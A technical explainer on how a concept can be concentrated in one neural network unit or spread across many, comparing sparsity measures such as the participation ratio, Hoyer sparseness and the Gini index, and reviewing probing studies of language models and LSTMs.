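# Limits on how a concept is spread across a neural network's units: sparsity and dispersion constraints

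## What it means for a concept to sit in one unit or in many

A neural network processes an input in layers, each producing a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Each position in the list is a unit (many papers say neuron, or hidden dimension). A unit's value on a given input is its activation, and the whole list is the layer's activation vector. Researchers often want to know which units carry a given concept, meaning a property of the input that people can name and label, such as "is a verb" or "is red". Sometimes a single unit carries the concept, but often many units each contribute a little.

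Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a scheme local if it represents each entity with its own computing element. In a distributed scheme, a pattern of activity over many elements represents each entity, and each element helps represent many entities. Researchers have since tried to push networks towards one arrangement or the other. A sparsity constraint is a penalty or rule that limits how many units carry a concept, while a dispersion constraint limits how much of a concept any one unit may carry. Whether either constraint is useful depends on what counts as a unit and when a unit is worth examining.

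### One concept in a layer of sixteen units

Suppose a layer has 16 units, and the network adds a fixed vector of length 1 to their activations whenever the current word is a verb. That vector is the concept's direction, and its 16 entries are the loadings, one per unit. A unit's share is its squared loading divided by the sum of all the squared loadings. The spread, which is calculated from the shares, measures how many units effectively carry the concept.

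| Where the concept sits | Loadings | Share of each unit involved | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 1 on unit 1, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 1 |
| Four units | 0.5 on units 1 to 4, 0 elsewhere | 0.25 | 4 |
| All units | 0.25 on every unit | 0.0625 | 16 |

A later layer can recover the concept by multiplying each activation by its loading and adding the results. For a verb, this weighted sum is 1 in every row (1 × 1, 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 and 16 × 0.25 × 0.25). But a person who watches only unit 1 sees a change of 1, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the row, and the smallest change is easy to miss if the unit's activation also varies for other reasons.

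Treating a concept as a direction is an assumption. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear when this assumption holds. In a linear representation, the vectors of all the concepts present add together. (The paper uses "feature" where this text uses "concept", and its term is broader because a feature may be a property that no person has a name for.) *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a picture of an elephant and a pink ball, whose vector should be close to the sum of the vectors for the elephant and the ball.

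### Why the answer depends on the coordinates

The three rows of the table are more closely related than they look. A rotation of the 16-dimensional space, given by a matrix whose entries are all 0.25 or −0.25, maps each axis to a direction with loadings of size 0.25 on all 16 units. If sixteen concepts each sit in one unit, this rotation spreads every one of them evenly across the layer.

If a layer is linear, rotating its coordinates need not change the function the network computes. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) shows this with a two-layer linear network, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Inserting a rotation O after the first layer and its inverse before the second gives W₂O⁻¹OW₁x, which is the same function. The number of units that carry a concept therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, and the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one choice.

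This matters for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Their layers communicate through a residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads from and writes to through linear maps. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, point out that one could rotate the stream, adjust the matrices around it and get an identical model. A direction chosen without regard to the axes is spread thinly across all d coordinates, with roughly 1/√d of its length on each, or 0.25 for 16 units. However, Elhage and colleagues suspect that training with Adam, the usual optimiser, gives the axes a significance that the architecture alone does not, because Adam scales the update of each coordinate separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, makes the same case more firmly.

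An elementwise non-linearity makes rotation matter much more directly. ReLU, the standard example, acts on each unit separately and replaces negative values with zero. If two units have values (−1, 1), ReLU outputs (0, 1). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, the values become (−1.41, 0) and the output is (0, 0). An input of (0, 0) also gives (0, 0), with or without the rotation. The rotation therefore gives the same output to two inputs that ReLU would otherwise have kept distinct, and no later layer can tell them apart.

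Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) identify which changes of coordinates a later layer can undo in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. Without a non-linearity, the layer can undo any invertible matrix. With ReLU, it can undo only reordering the units, multiplying each by a positive number, or a combination of the two. These operations preserve the set of axes, which is the mathematical reason for studying single units in a ReLU layer rather than arbitrary mixtures of them.

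Elhage and colleagues call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) stresses that the privileged axes are whichever ones the activation function acts along, and that these are the standard axes only by convention. In a transformer, only some activations have a privileged basis. The MLP block, the part of each layer that processes one position at a time, expands its input, applies an elementwise non-linearity and projects the result back down. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, treat the activations before that last projection as having a privileged basis and the block's output as having none. Saying that one unit carries a concept is therefore a stronger claim inside the block than in the residual stream.

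Even in a ReLU layer the shares are not entirely fixed, because units can be rescaled by positive factors without changing the function the network computes. In the four-unit example, doubling the first unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function the same but changes the loadings to 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which raises the first unit's share from 0.25 to 0.57. Shares are therefore comparable only when the units are on a common scale.

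### More concepts than units

A privileged basis makes concepts more likely to line up with units but does not guarantee it, and superposition is the main reason they might not. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that a layer of m units has at most m perpendicular directions, so if a network represents more than m features in that layer, some of them must overlap.

Sixteen units can represent twenty concepts if each concept is spread over four units and no two concepts share more than one unit. If the units are arranged in a four-by-four grid, the rows and columns form eight such sets of four, and twelve more can be found without any two of the twenty sharing more than one unit. Each concept has a loading of 0.5 on each of its four units. Two concepts that share a unit overlap by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so when only one is present, the weighted sum for the other is 0.25 instead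 of 0, an error called interference. A later unit can remove this error by subtracting 0.25 and clipping at zero, which still leaves 0.75 when the concept is present. But if four concepts that each overlap with an absent concept occur together, their interference adds up to 1, and the absent concept looks present.

A network benefits from representing more concepts than it has units when most concepts are absent from most inputs, and Elhage and colleagues argue that superposition arises under this condition. The potential gain is large because, if a small overlap is tolerable, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

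### Three things called sparsity

Sparsity here means that only a few units represent each concept. The term also refers to two other properties, and researchers do not always specify which one they mean.

Sparsity can mean that few units are active for each input. Neuroscientists call this population sparseness and distinguish it from lifetime sparseness, which describes a single unit that responds to few stimuli. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* defines both terms. Sparsity can also mean that each unit responds to few concepts. A unit that responds to a single concept is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic.

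Research on disentanglement, which tries to learn codes that separate the factors behind the data, has its own terms for two of the three. *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018) defines a code as compact if each factor is associated with only one or a few dimensions, and modular if each dimension carries information about at most one factor. The old definition of a distributed representation combined the opposites of these two properties, many units per concept and many concepts per unit.

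They come apart easily, as five ways of using a 16-unit layer show.

| Arrangement | Units per concept | Active units per input | Concepts per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen concepts on a unit each, nearly all present at once | 1 | nearly 16 | 1 |
| Two concepts, each on eight duplicate units | 8 | 0, 8 or 16 | 1 |
| One unit for every pairing of four colours with four shapes | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Twenty concepts packed in the grid above | 4 | 4, if one concept is present | 5 |
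| Thirty-two mutually exclusive concepts, two to a unit | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The colours and shapes follow an example that Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, takes from the neuroscience literature. An image of one red circle activates only one unit, the sparsest possible activity, while the concept "red" is spread over four. A probe, meaning a simple classifier trained to read a concept from the activations, would easily detect "red" by summing those four. Olah nevertheless holds that the layer has no "red" feature, only features for red circles, red squares and so on, so a successful probe is weaker evidence of a feature than it seems.

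Training can favor a unit that fires for two concepts that never occur together, even though the unit's activity doesn't show which one is present. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why, using an example with one unit that either fires or stays silent and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which are never present together and each call for a different next word. If the unit fires only for A, the prediction is perfect a quarter of the time and a three-way guess otherwise, so the average cross-entropy loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for A and B, every prediction is a two-way guess, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. Forcing activity to be sparse does not prevent this, though the argument depends on the loss function and may not apply to mean squared error.

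### What goes wrong at either extreme

If a concept sits in one unit, ablating that unit (setting its activation to zero) removes the concept. In the four-unit example, ablating one unit only lowers the weighted sum from 1 to 0.75.

A less obvious problem is that the unit may respond to something that is only correlated with the concept. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) observe in *Measuring Disentanglement* that colour depends statistically on the type of fruit in a collection of fruit images. Suppose that all the bananas in the collection are yellow and nothing else is. A unit that responds to yellow then matches the label "is a banana" on every image, and only an image of something like a lemon or an unripe banana would reveal the difference. A dispersion constraint is meant to bring in other evidence, such as the banana's curved outline, but it may not, because four units that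 all respond to yellow would also satisfy it.

At the other extreme, a concept is spread over 400 units with a loading of 0.05 on each, so no single unit reveals much about it. Zeroing any four of them lowers the weighted sum from 1 to 0.99, and zeroing half of them still leaves 0.5, which a probe may well detect. Editing the concept unit by unit requires changing all 400, and under superposition each of those units also serves other concepts. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, gives the example of two units that carry five features each, where the one weight between them governs 25 possible connections. People therefore lose the ability to monitor a concept while the network runs, or to change it and predict the result.

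Spreading a concept thinly across many units is a less serious problem when its direction is known, because subtracting the concept's component along that direction takes one operation however many units are involved. Carbonneau and colleagues make a related point with a thought experiment. Rotating a perfectly disentangled code leaves its factors just as independent, but existing metrics would score it lower because they measure along the axes. Thin spreading does the most harm when the direction is unknown, when it overlaps with other directions, or when the available tools work on one unit at a time.

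### Hiding, and the price of a constraint

Papers on these constraints sometimes describe a network as "hiding" a concept. The word refers to an effect of optimising under a penalty and doesn't imply intent. Training minimises the sum of the task loss and the penalty, so any change that reduces the penalty without affecting the task loss lowers the total, even if the designer didn't intend that change. The simplest example is free rescaling. If the penalty depends on the size of activations in a ReLU layer, halving them all and doubling the outgoing weights reduces the penalty without changing what the network computes. The penalty can also fall when a concept goes off-axis, meaning that it is present in a combination of units but not visible in any single one. Detecting this requires dedicated tests. The polysemantic unit described by Bricken and colleagues also arises because training lowers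 the total loss.

Fidelity is how much of its original performance a network keeps under a constraint. The measure needs to be specified: task accuracy, language-modelling loss, probe accuracy, or the error in reconstructing the original activations. This is because a network can stay the same on one measure and get worse on another.

A constraint removes options, so it cannot lower the best achievable training loss and will probably raise it, although performance on new data may improve or worsen. Training loss often rises because the network has room for fewer concepts. If each of the 16 units may serve only one concept, four of the twenty packed concepts must be dropped. If every concept must also occupy at least four units, only four concepts fit.

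A limit on the number of units can also distort a concept, depending on the concept's shape. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of an angle. Limiting it to one unit introduces a break that isn't in the data, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same angle but lie at opposite ends of the unit's scale. Two units holding the sine and cosine keep them close together.

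## How the spread of a concept is measured

If a concept loads equally on k units and not at all on the others, its spread is uncontroversially k. Real loadings are uneven, usually with a few large values and many small ones, so the measured spread depends on how much weight the formula gives the small values. Common formulas weight these values so differently that they can rank the same two concepts in opposite orders.

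### Five formulas

A concept's shares p₁ to pₙ add up to 1. In the table, L1 is the sum of the absolute loadings and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, so L1/L2 equals the sum of √pᵢ. In the Gini index, c₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest absolute loading.

| Measure | Formula | Concept on one unit | Equal on all n units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | max pᵢ | 1 | 1/n |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σpᵢ² | 1 | n |
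| Exponential of the entropy | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) | 1 | n |
| Hoyer's sparseness | (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Gini index | 1 − 2 Σ (c₍ₖ₎/L1) · (n − k + ½)/n | 1 − 1/n | 0 |

The participation ratio and the exponential of the entropy are counts of units, and they rise as a concept spreads. The other three rise as it becomes more concentrated. Applied to the 16-unit layer, with one new arrangement in the last row, they give:

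| Where the concept sits | Largest share | Participation ratio | Exp. of entropy | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Four equal units | 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Sixteen equal units | 0.06 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| One unit with 90%, fifteen splitting the rest | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.81 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The lopsided concept in the last row is nearly a single-unit concept when measured by the participation ratio, but it is more spread out than a concept on four equal units when measured by Hoyer's sparseness or the Gini index.

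### Why the measures disagree

The dominant unit has a loading of √0.9, or about 0.95, and each of the other fifteen has a loading of about 0.08. The participation ratio squares the shares, so the fifteen small units add only 0.0007 to the dominant unit's 0.81. Hoyer's sparseness adds up the loadings without squaring them, so the fifteen small units contribute 1.22, more than the dominant unit's 0.95.

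Tubiana and Monasson (2017), in *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, use a formula that covers both cases, (Σ|wᵢ|ᵃ)² / Σ|wᵢ|²ᵃ, where wᵢ are the loadings. With a = 2 it is the participation ratio defined above. With a = 1 it is (L1/L2)², which determines Hoyer's sparseness for a given n. The lopsided concept has a spread of 4.72 units at a = 1, 1.23 at a = 2 and 1.02 at a = 3, so only a = 1 gives it a larger spread than a concept loaded equally on four units. Tubiana and Monasson used the formula to count the strongly active hidden units in a restricted Boltzmann machine, a two-layer generative network. They chose a = 3 because many weakly active units inflated the count at a = 2. In a machine with 400 hidden units trained on handwritten digits, they found about 20 strongly active units per generated digit.

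The gap grows with layer width. If one of 4,096 units has a 90% share and the others split the rest equally, the participation ratio is still 1.23, but the count at a = 1 is about 449.

The squaring is responsible, rather than anything peculiar to one formula, because it also reverses the order of the two cases under the Gini index. Computed from the shares instead of the loadings, the index is 0.84 for the lopsided concept and still 0.75 for four equal units.

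Both orders are valid, for different purposes. Zeroing the dominant unit lowers the concept's weighted sum from 1 to 0.1, so the concept is nearly local for someone who monitors or ablates single units. But the fifteen small loadings together form a vector of length √0.1, or about 0.32. If every unit carries independent noise of the same size, a probe retrained on those fifteen units still has about a third of the original signal-to-noise ratio, so the small loadings matter a good deal to someone who wants to erase the concept.

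### Axioms for a sparsity measure

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tried to settle which measure to use by stating six properties that a sparsity measure should have, four of which come from the economics of inequality. They compared fifteen measures, including the reciprocal of the participation ratio, which they call κ₄.

| Criterion | Change to the loadings | Required effect on sparsity | κ₄ | Hoyer | Gini |
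|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move some loading from a larger unit to a smaller one, keeping their order | Falls | fails | passes | passes |
| Scaling | Multiply all loadings by one positive number | None | passes | passes | passes |
| Rising Tide | Add the same amount to every loading | Falls | passes | passes | passes |
| Cloning | Append a copy of the whole list | None | fails | fails | passes |
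| Bill Gates | Make one loading larger and larger | Rises | passes | passes | passes |
| Babies | Add units with zero loading | Rises | fails | passes | passes |

Only the Gini index meets all six criteria, and Hurley and Rickard recommend it. Their recommendation is weaker for measuring the spread of a concept, because two of the participation ratio's three failures follow from its being a count. If a concept is spread equally over four units, the participation ratio is 4 whether the layer has 16 units or 4,096, while Hoyer's sparseness rises from 0.67 to 0.98. Cloning a four-unit concept gives an eight-unit concept, so a count should double. The Gini index treats four units out of 16 and eight out of 32 as equally sparse, which is useful for comparing layers of different widths but doesn't show how many units someone must inspect. Hurley and Rickard themselves call the Cloning criterion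 "somewhat controversial".

The Robin Hood failure can occur when loading, rather than share, is moved from a larger unit to a smaller one. With loadings of 0.3, 1 and 2, moving 0.01 from the middle one to the smallest should raise the participation ratio, but it lowers it slightly, from 1.523 to 1.518. The transfer reduces the sum of squares, so the untouched largest unit's share rises from 78.6% to 78.8%. If the transfer is in shares, the participation ratio always rises. Entropy behaves the same way. Hurley and Rickard's table lists Shannon entropy as failing all six criteria, but its failure on Scaling cannot be right for the formula they print, which depends only on shares.

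The plain L1 norm, a very common penalty, fails the Scaling criterion, so shrinking every loading by the same factor lowers the penalty without changing how the concept is spread. L1 also fails the Robin Hood criterion, because moving weight from a larger loading to a smaller one can leave the norm unchanged. For example, the loadings (0, 1, 3, 5) and (0, 2, 3, 4) both sum to 9.

### What this means for a penalty

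A dispersion constraint needs a measure that small loadings cannot satisfy on their own. Suppose a designer wants to stop concepts from depending on one unit and sets each limit at the value that four equal units would give. Requiring Hoyer's sparseness to be at most 0.67 still allows one of the 16 units a 93% share if the others split the remainder evenly. Requiring a participation ratio of at least 4 limits the largest share to 48%. Capping the largest share at 25% is stricter and guarantees a participation ratio of at least 4, but the gradient of a penalty on the largest share acts only on whichever unit is currently largest.

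For a sparsity constraint, by contrast, L1/L2 is preferable to the participation ratio. A concept can have a participation ratio below 1.25 and still have non-zero loadings on all 16 units. The gradient of the participation ratio with respect to a loading approaches zero as the loading does, so the penalty leaves small loadings small but non-zero. The gradient of L1/L2 does not vanish in this way and can push small loadings to zero. Hurley and Rickard point out that a direct count of the non-zero loadings has no useful gradient and treats a tiny loading like a large one.

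The form of the penalty also matters. Hurley and Rickard found that κ₄ changes little until a vector is already quite sparse, which made them worry about using it as an optimisation objective. Going from sixteen equal units to eight raises κ₄ by only 0.06, while going from two to one raises it by 0.5. The logarithm of the participation ratio changes by the same amount each time the number of equal units is halved.

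### Accuracy with only k units

All five formulas need loadings, but a probe restricted to k units does not. A researcher finds the k units that best predict the concept, trains a classifier on only those, and plots its accuracy as k grows. If accuracy is as high with one unit as with hundreds, one unit is enough to read the concept. If accuracy climbs until k = 4, reading the concept takes about four units.

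The curve is simply related to the shares in the idealised case where noise is independent and equal across units. The best k units are then those with the largest shares, and the probe's squared signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to their combined share. One unit gives 90% of the maximum squared ratio for the lopsided concept and 25% for the concept on four equal units.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, applied this method to seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They probed for more than 100 concepts in ten categories, including parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people. The probes used the activations of MLP units just after the non-linearity, where the basis is privileged. Finding the best k of several thousand units is computationally intractable in general, so Gurnee and colleagues compared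 several shortcuts. The simplest ranks units by the difference between their mean activations with and without the concept. The most elaborate can prove that its subset is optimal, but only among 50 units preselected by the simple ranking, and it often hit a one-minute time limit.

Each probe was scored by F1, which combines the fraction of its detections that are correct with the fraction of true cases it finds. With the simple ranking, the average F1 in the best layer was 0.83 for one unit, 0.87 for four and 0.89 for eight. The proof-based method reached 0.90 with eight. Probes on randomly chosen units scored 0.57 with one unit and 0.76 with eight, so a curve of F1 against the number of units is hard to interpret without this baseline.

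The averages combine different patterns. In early layers, many units each responded to unrelated word sequences. Three such units each fired for "social security" among other things, and the sum of their activations separated that phrase almost perfectly from everything else observed. In middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found single units that seemed dedicated to one context, such as French text or Go code, though they caution that proving a unit responds to nothing else is extremely difficult. Larger models needed fewer units on average, but not for every concept. The number changed little for parts of speech and compound words, and a broad concept such as "in capital letters" could split into units for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, which makes it look more spread out. A probe for false statements kept improving until about k = 1,024, where it reached 90% accuracy.

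These results are from 2023 and cover one model family trained on one dataset. Gurnee and colleagues expected their basic findings to carry over to GPT-4 but did not test that.

The curve is also ambiguous in ways that loadings do not resolve. Low accuracy at k = 1 and high accuracy at k = 3 may mean that three units carry one concept in superposition, or that the concept is a compound, such as "living female soccer player", with a separate unit for each part. For a concept that is a union, such as "athlete", researchers can check whether the units fire together or only one at a time, but that check does not work for compounds. Accuracy can also level off before the useful units run out, because extra units may widen the margin between positive and negative cases without changing any classification. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also plotted the probe's logistic loss, which fell steadily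 as k increased and then stopped falling at a kink. They suggest that this kink may mark the true number of units involved.

### Completeness and capacity

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, define the completeness of a known factor as 1 minus the entropy of the units' relative importance in predicting it, with logarithms to base n. *DCI-ES* (2022) equates completeness with what the disentanglement literature calls compactness. With 16 units, completeness is 1 for a concept on one unit, 0.5 for a concept spread equally over four and 0 for a concept spread equally over all 16. With lasso, a linear regression under an L1 penalty, importance is the absolute weight, not its square, so a tail of small weights counts heavily. If the weights match the loadings, the lopsided concept has a completeness of 0.20, well below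 that of four equal units. Squaring the weights would give 0.79. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) similarly objects that, in the companion score for the number of factors per unit, a near-uniform tail of small importances makes the entropy large even when one factor clearly dominates. Eastwood and Williams tested their scores on rendered images of a teapot with five known factors (two viewing angles and three colour channels). With lasso, average completeness was 0.32 for principal components analysis and 0.72 for InfoGAN, a generative network trained to give its inputs separate meanings. They warn that the score is not valid when the data determine the factors only up to a rotation.

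A concept's capacity is the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) defines the capacity of concept i as (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)², where wᵢ is its vector of loadings and the sum runs over all concepts, including i. Rotating the layer changes no dot product, so sixteen perpendicular concepts each have a capacity of 1 whether they sit on one unit apiece or on all sixteen. In the grid of twenty packed concepts, each overlaps sixteen others by 0.25, which gives it a capacity of 1/(1 + 16 × 0.0625), or 0.5. Total capacity cannot exceed the number of dimensions. When it is divided optimally, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every concept that has part of a dimension. Concepts important enough to stay above that threshold get a full dimension, and those that never reach it get none.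 In the paper's toy model with quadratic activations, concepts share dimensions only if the inputs have kurtosis above 3, meaning heavier tails than a normal distribution, as rarely present concepts do. Capacity is useful for estimating how many concepts a constraint will leave without capacity, but it does not show how many units any concept occupies. The class selectivity index, which scores one unit's preference for one class, does not show this either.

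### What distorts every measure

The first problem is unit scale, because units in a ReLU network can be rescaled without changing the network's output. Doubling one unit's activation in the four-unit example, which raised that unit's share to 57%, lowers the participation ratio of the loadings from 4 to 2.58. But a probe's weight on that unit halves, so the share computed from the probe is 8%. Eastwood and Williams rescale every input to a variance of 1 before fitting lasso, which removes the discrepancy but makes the result depend on how much each unit varies in the chosen dataset.

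Correlated units make the measured spread ambiguous even when all units are on a common scale. If two units always have the same activation, a probe predicts equally well with weights (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5), but the participation ratio is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. An L1 penalty is the same for both, while a penalty on squared weights is lower for the even split (elastic-net probes combine the two). The reported spread therefore depends partly on the probe. A k-limited probe may leave out the duplicate, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, so its curve shows how few units suffice but can miss many others that carry the same information. Using differences in mean activation as loadings avoids the arbitrary split, but it also includes any unit that responds to something correlated with the concept.

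The choice of predictor can matter as much as the choice of network. When Eastwood and Williams replaced lasso with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the completeness of the same principal components rose from 0.32 to 0.52. The ranking of two variants of the variational autoencoder, another generative network, also reversed. Some of the change is legitimate, since a random forest can use non-linear codes that lasso cannot. The 2024 thesis *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* also found the scores sensitive to the set-up. It uses linear regression and measures a unit's importance by how much performance drops after that unit's values are shuffled. This measure still depends on how the fitted model divided the weight between duplicate units.

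A probe can read a concept from units that the network does not use. Gurnee and colleagues found units that predicted a person's gender, occupation or whether the person was alive, but zeroing them one at a time had very little effect on the model's answers to questions about those facts. They suggest that the network may have computed the fact earlier, with these units merely responding to it, or that other units may have compensated for the zeroed one. Only under the second explanation does the network use the unit for the concept, along with several others. Distinguishing the two explanations requires causal tests, which change the units and measure the effect on the network's behavior.

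## Sparse and grouped probes on a trained model

A researcher looking for the units behind a concept can constrain the probe alone. Unlike a penalty on activations during training, a penalty on the probe's weights leaves the network and the concept's spread across its units unchanged. It can affect the probe's accuracy but not the network's. When several sets of units predict the concept about equally well, the penalty determines which set the probe relies on, and it is hard to know how much that reveals about the network.

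The usual probe is a logistic regression. For each label, such as "verb", it multiplies every activation by a weight θ and adds up the results, and a softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Training minimises

−Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

where the first sum runs over the training examples and the other two over the probe's weights. With only the λ₁ term (L1) this is a lasso probe, with only the λ₂ term (L2) a ridge probe, and with both an elastic-net probe. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, introduced the combination as a general statistical method. A k-limited probe fixes the number of units in advance, whereas here the number depends on the two coefficients.

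### Two identical units

Suppose again that two units always have the same activation, so only the sum of their weights, w₁ + w₂, affects the probe's output. Suppose the best sum is 1.

| Weights | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

When two weights sum to 1, the L1 penalty is 1 for every split without a negative weight. The L2 penalty, w₁² + w₂², equals ½(w₁ + w₂)² + ½(w₁ − w₂)². The first term is constant because the sum is fixed, and the second is zero only when the weights are equal, so an equal split has the smallest L2 penalty. With both penalties, the L1 part is the same for every split without a negative weight, so even a tiny λ₂ on the L2 part produces equal weights.

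Real units are rarely identical, and under L1 a small difference between two similar units is enough to put all the weight on one of them. If the second unit responds 99% as strongly as the first, the same output takes a weight of 1 on the first unit or 1.01 on the second. The L1 penalty is lowest with all the weight on the first unit, so lasso drops the second. Ridge gives them nearly equal weights, 0.505 and 0.500. Noise in the training sample can determine which of two similar units looks slightly better, so lasso may select a different one on a different sample.

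L1 also removes weak units. The L1 penalty rises at a constant rate λ₁ as a weight moves away from zero, so the weight stays at zero unless moving it lowers the prediction loss faster than that. The L2 penalty is almost flat near zero, so a ridge probe gives nearly every unit some weight. In the elastic net, L1 excludes units that contribute little, while L2 makes strongly correlated units tend to enter or leave the model together, which Zou and Hastie call a grouping effect. The method sets no explicit minimum or maximum on group size.

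The grouping effect is weaker when the weights are small. If the second unit responds r times as strongly as the first and the pair's total weight must be s, the elastic net drops the second unit whenever λ₁(1 − r) ≥ 2rλ₂s. If λ₁ = λ₂ and the second unit responds 90% as strongly, this happens for any s below about 0.056. A probe that sums thousands of activations can easily have weights that small, and then it behaves much like lasso.

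### What the penalties cost in accuracy

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues applied elastic-net probes to LSTMs, a recurrent architecture that transformers have largely replaced. They trained two-layer translation models between English and French and from German to English, along with language models on the same source text. They then trained the probes on 20,000 sentences to predict each word's part of speech, morphological tag or semantic tag. They chose the elastic net because they expected some properties to be encoded in individual units and others in groups of units.

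To choose the coefficients, they measured accuracy on English part-of-speech tags over a grid of values.

| Coefficient | L1 alone | L2 alone | Both at this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.01% | 94.01% | 94.01% |
| 0.000001 | 93.95% | 94.01% | 93.95% |
| 0.00001 | 93.41% | 94.01% | 93.40% |
| 0.0001 | 90.87% | 93.99% | 90.85% |
| 0.001 | 82.80% | 93.71% | 82.71% |
| 0.01 | 47.73% | 91.28% | 46.06% |
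| 0.1 | 14.30% | 80.51% | 14.30% |

They chose 0.00001 for both the L1 and L2 coefficients, which lowers accuracy by 0.61 percentage points, nearly all of it due to L1. At 0.0001, L1 alone lowers accuracy by 3.14 points and L2 alone by 0.02. A lookup that gives each word its most frequent tag scores 91.6% on the test set, so an L1 coefficient of 0.0001 removes roughly all the accuracy that the activations add over the lookup.

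At equal coefficients, L1 pushes harder than L2 on any weight below 0.5 in magnitude, because L1 applies a force of λ₁ and L2 a force of 2λ₂|θ|. The steeper fall under L1 therefore doesn't show that concentrating a probe is inherently more harmful to its performance than spreading it out. The grid also omits the number of units in use at each setting, so it shows the effect of changing a coefficient, but measuring the effect of using fewer units would require a different experiment.

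### Ranking the units

Dalvi and colleagues ranked units using weight mass, the sum of the absolute weights for a label. For each label, they selected the units with the largest absolute weights until these made up a small percentage of the mass, then pooled the selected units across labels. They raised the percentage step by step, adding newly selected units to the end of the list. A unit with a large share of any one label's weight mass therefore appears early.

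They tested the ranking in two ways. In the first, they masked all but the top or bottom units (set their activations to zero) and reused the trained probe. In the second, they trained a new probe on the selected units alone. The results for English part-of-speech tags were:

| Units kept | Translation, masked | Translation, retrained | Language model, masked | Language model, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
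| All | 93.5% | 93.5% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% | 54.2% | 85.8% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% | 18.4% | 62.4% |
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% | 72.4% | 89.4% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% | 24.7% | 79.2% |

Masking makes the information look far more concentrated than retraining does. A masked probe keeps the weights it learned on all the units, so it fails when most of its input is removed. A retrained probe can learn new weights, and it reaches 80.6% accuracy even with only the bottom-ranked tenth of the translation-model units. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that the information is distributed across units but skewed towards the top-ranked ones. The skew was larger in the language models. They suggest that translation models may distribute information more, but note that their translation models read text in both directions and their language models in only one.

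They also compared word classes by counting how many units made up the top 25% of each label's weight mass in the translation models. Open classes, which readily gain new words, took the most units, with several dozen each for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Closed categories such as end-of-sentence marks, wh-adverbs (like "when") and German postpositions took fewer than ten, and names of months took only a couple.

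These counts are useful for comparing classes but understate the spread, because a concept with equal weights on eight units would count as two. Closed classes contain few words, so a probe may succeed by recognising each word, even if no unit represents the class. One unit that Dalvi and colleagues labelled "Month" had "presidential" among its ten strongest words.

To test whether the translation model itself depended on the units the probe had ranked, the researchers zeroed them and measured translation quality. They compared the results with a label-free ranking, which scored each unit by its highest correlation with any unit in separately trained models. Zeroing the top 50 units in the label-free ranking, 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU (a score for overlap with reference translations) by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5. Zeroing units in the probe's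 order lowered BLEU less than starting from the top of the label-free ranking but more than starting from the bottom, so the probe had found units that mattered to translation, but not the ones that mattered most.

### Pre-trained transformers from 2020 to 2022

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues extended the method to BERT, XLNet, and both the transformer and original recurrent versions of ELMo in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020). They joined the activations of all layers into one vector, ranked the units, and retrained the probe on a growing set of the top-ranked units until its accuracy came within half a point of the full probe's.

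| Task | BERT | XLNet | Transformer ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 4% | 4% | 6% | 12% |
| Semantic tags | 4% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Phrase boundaries (chunking) | 10% | 10% | 12% | 32% |
| Detailed syntactic roles (CCG tags) | 15% | 15% | 33% | 33% |

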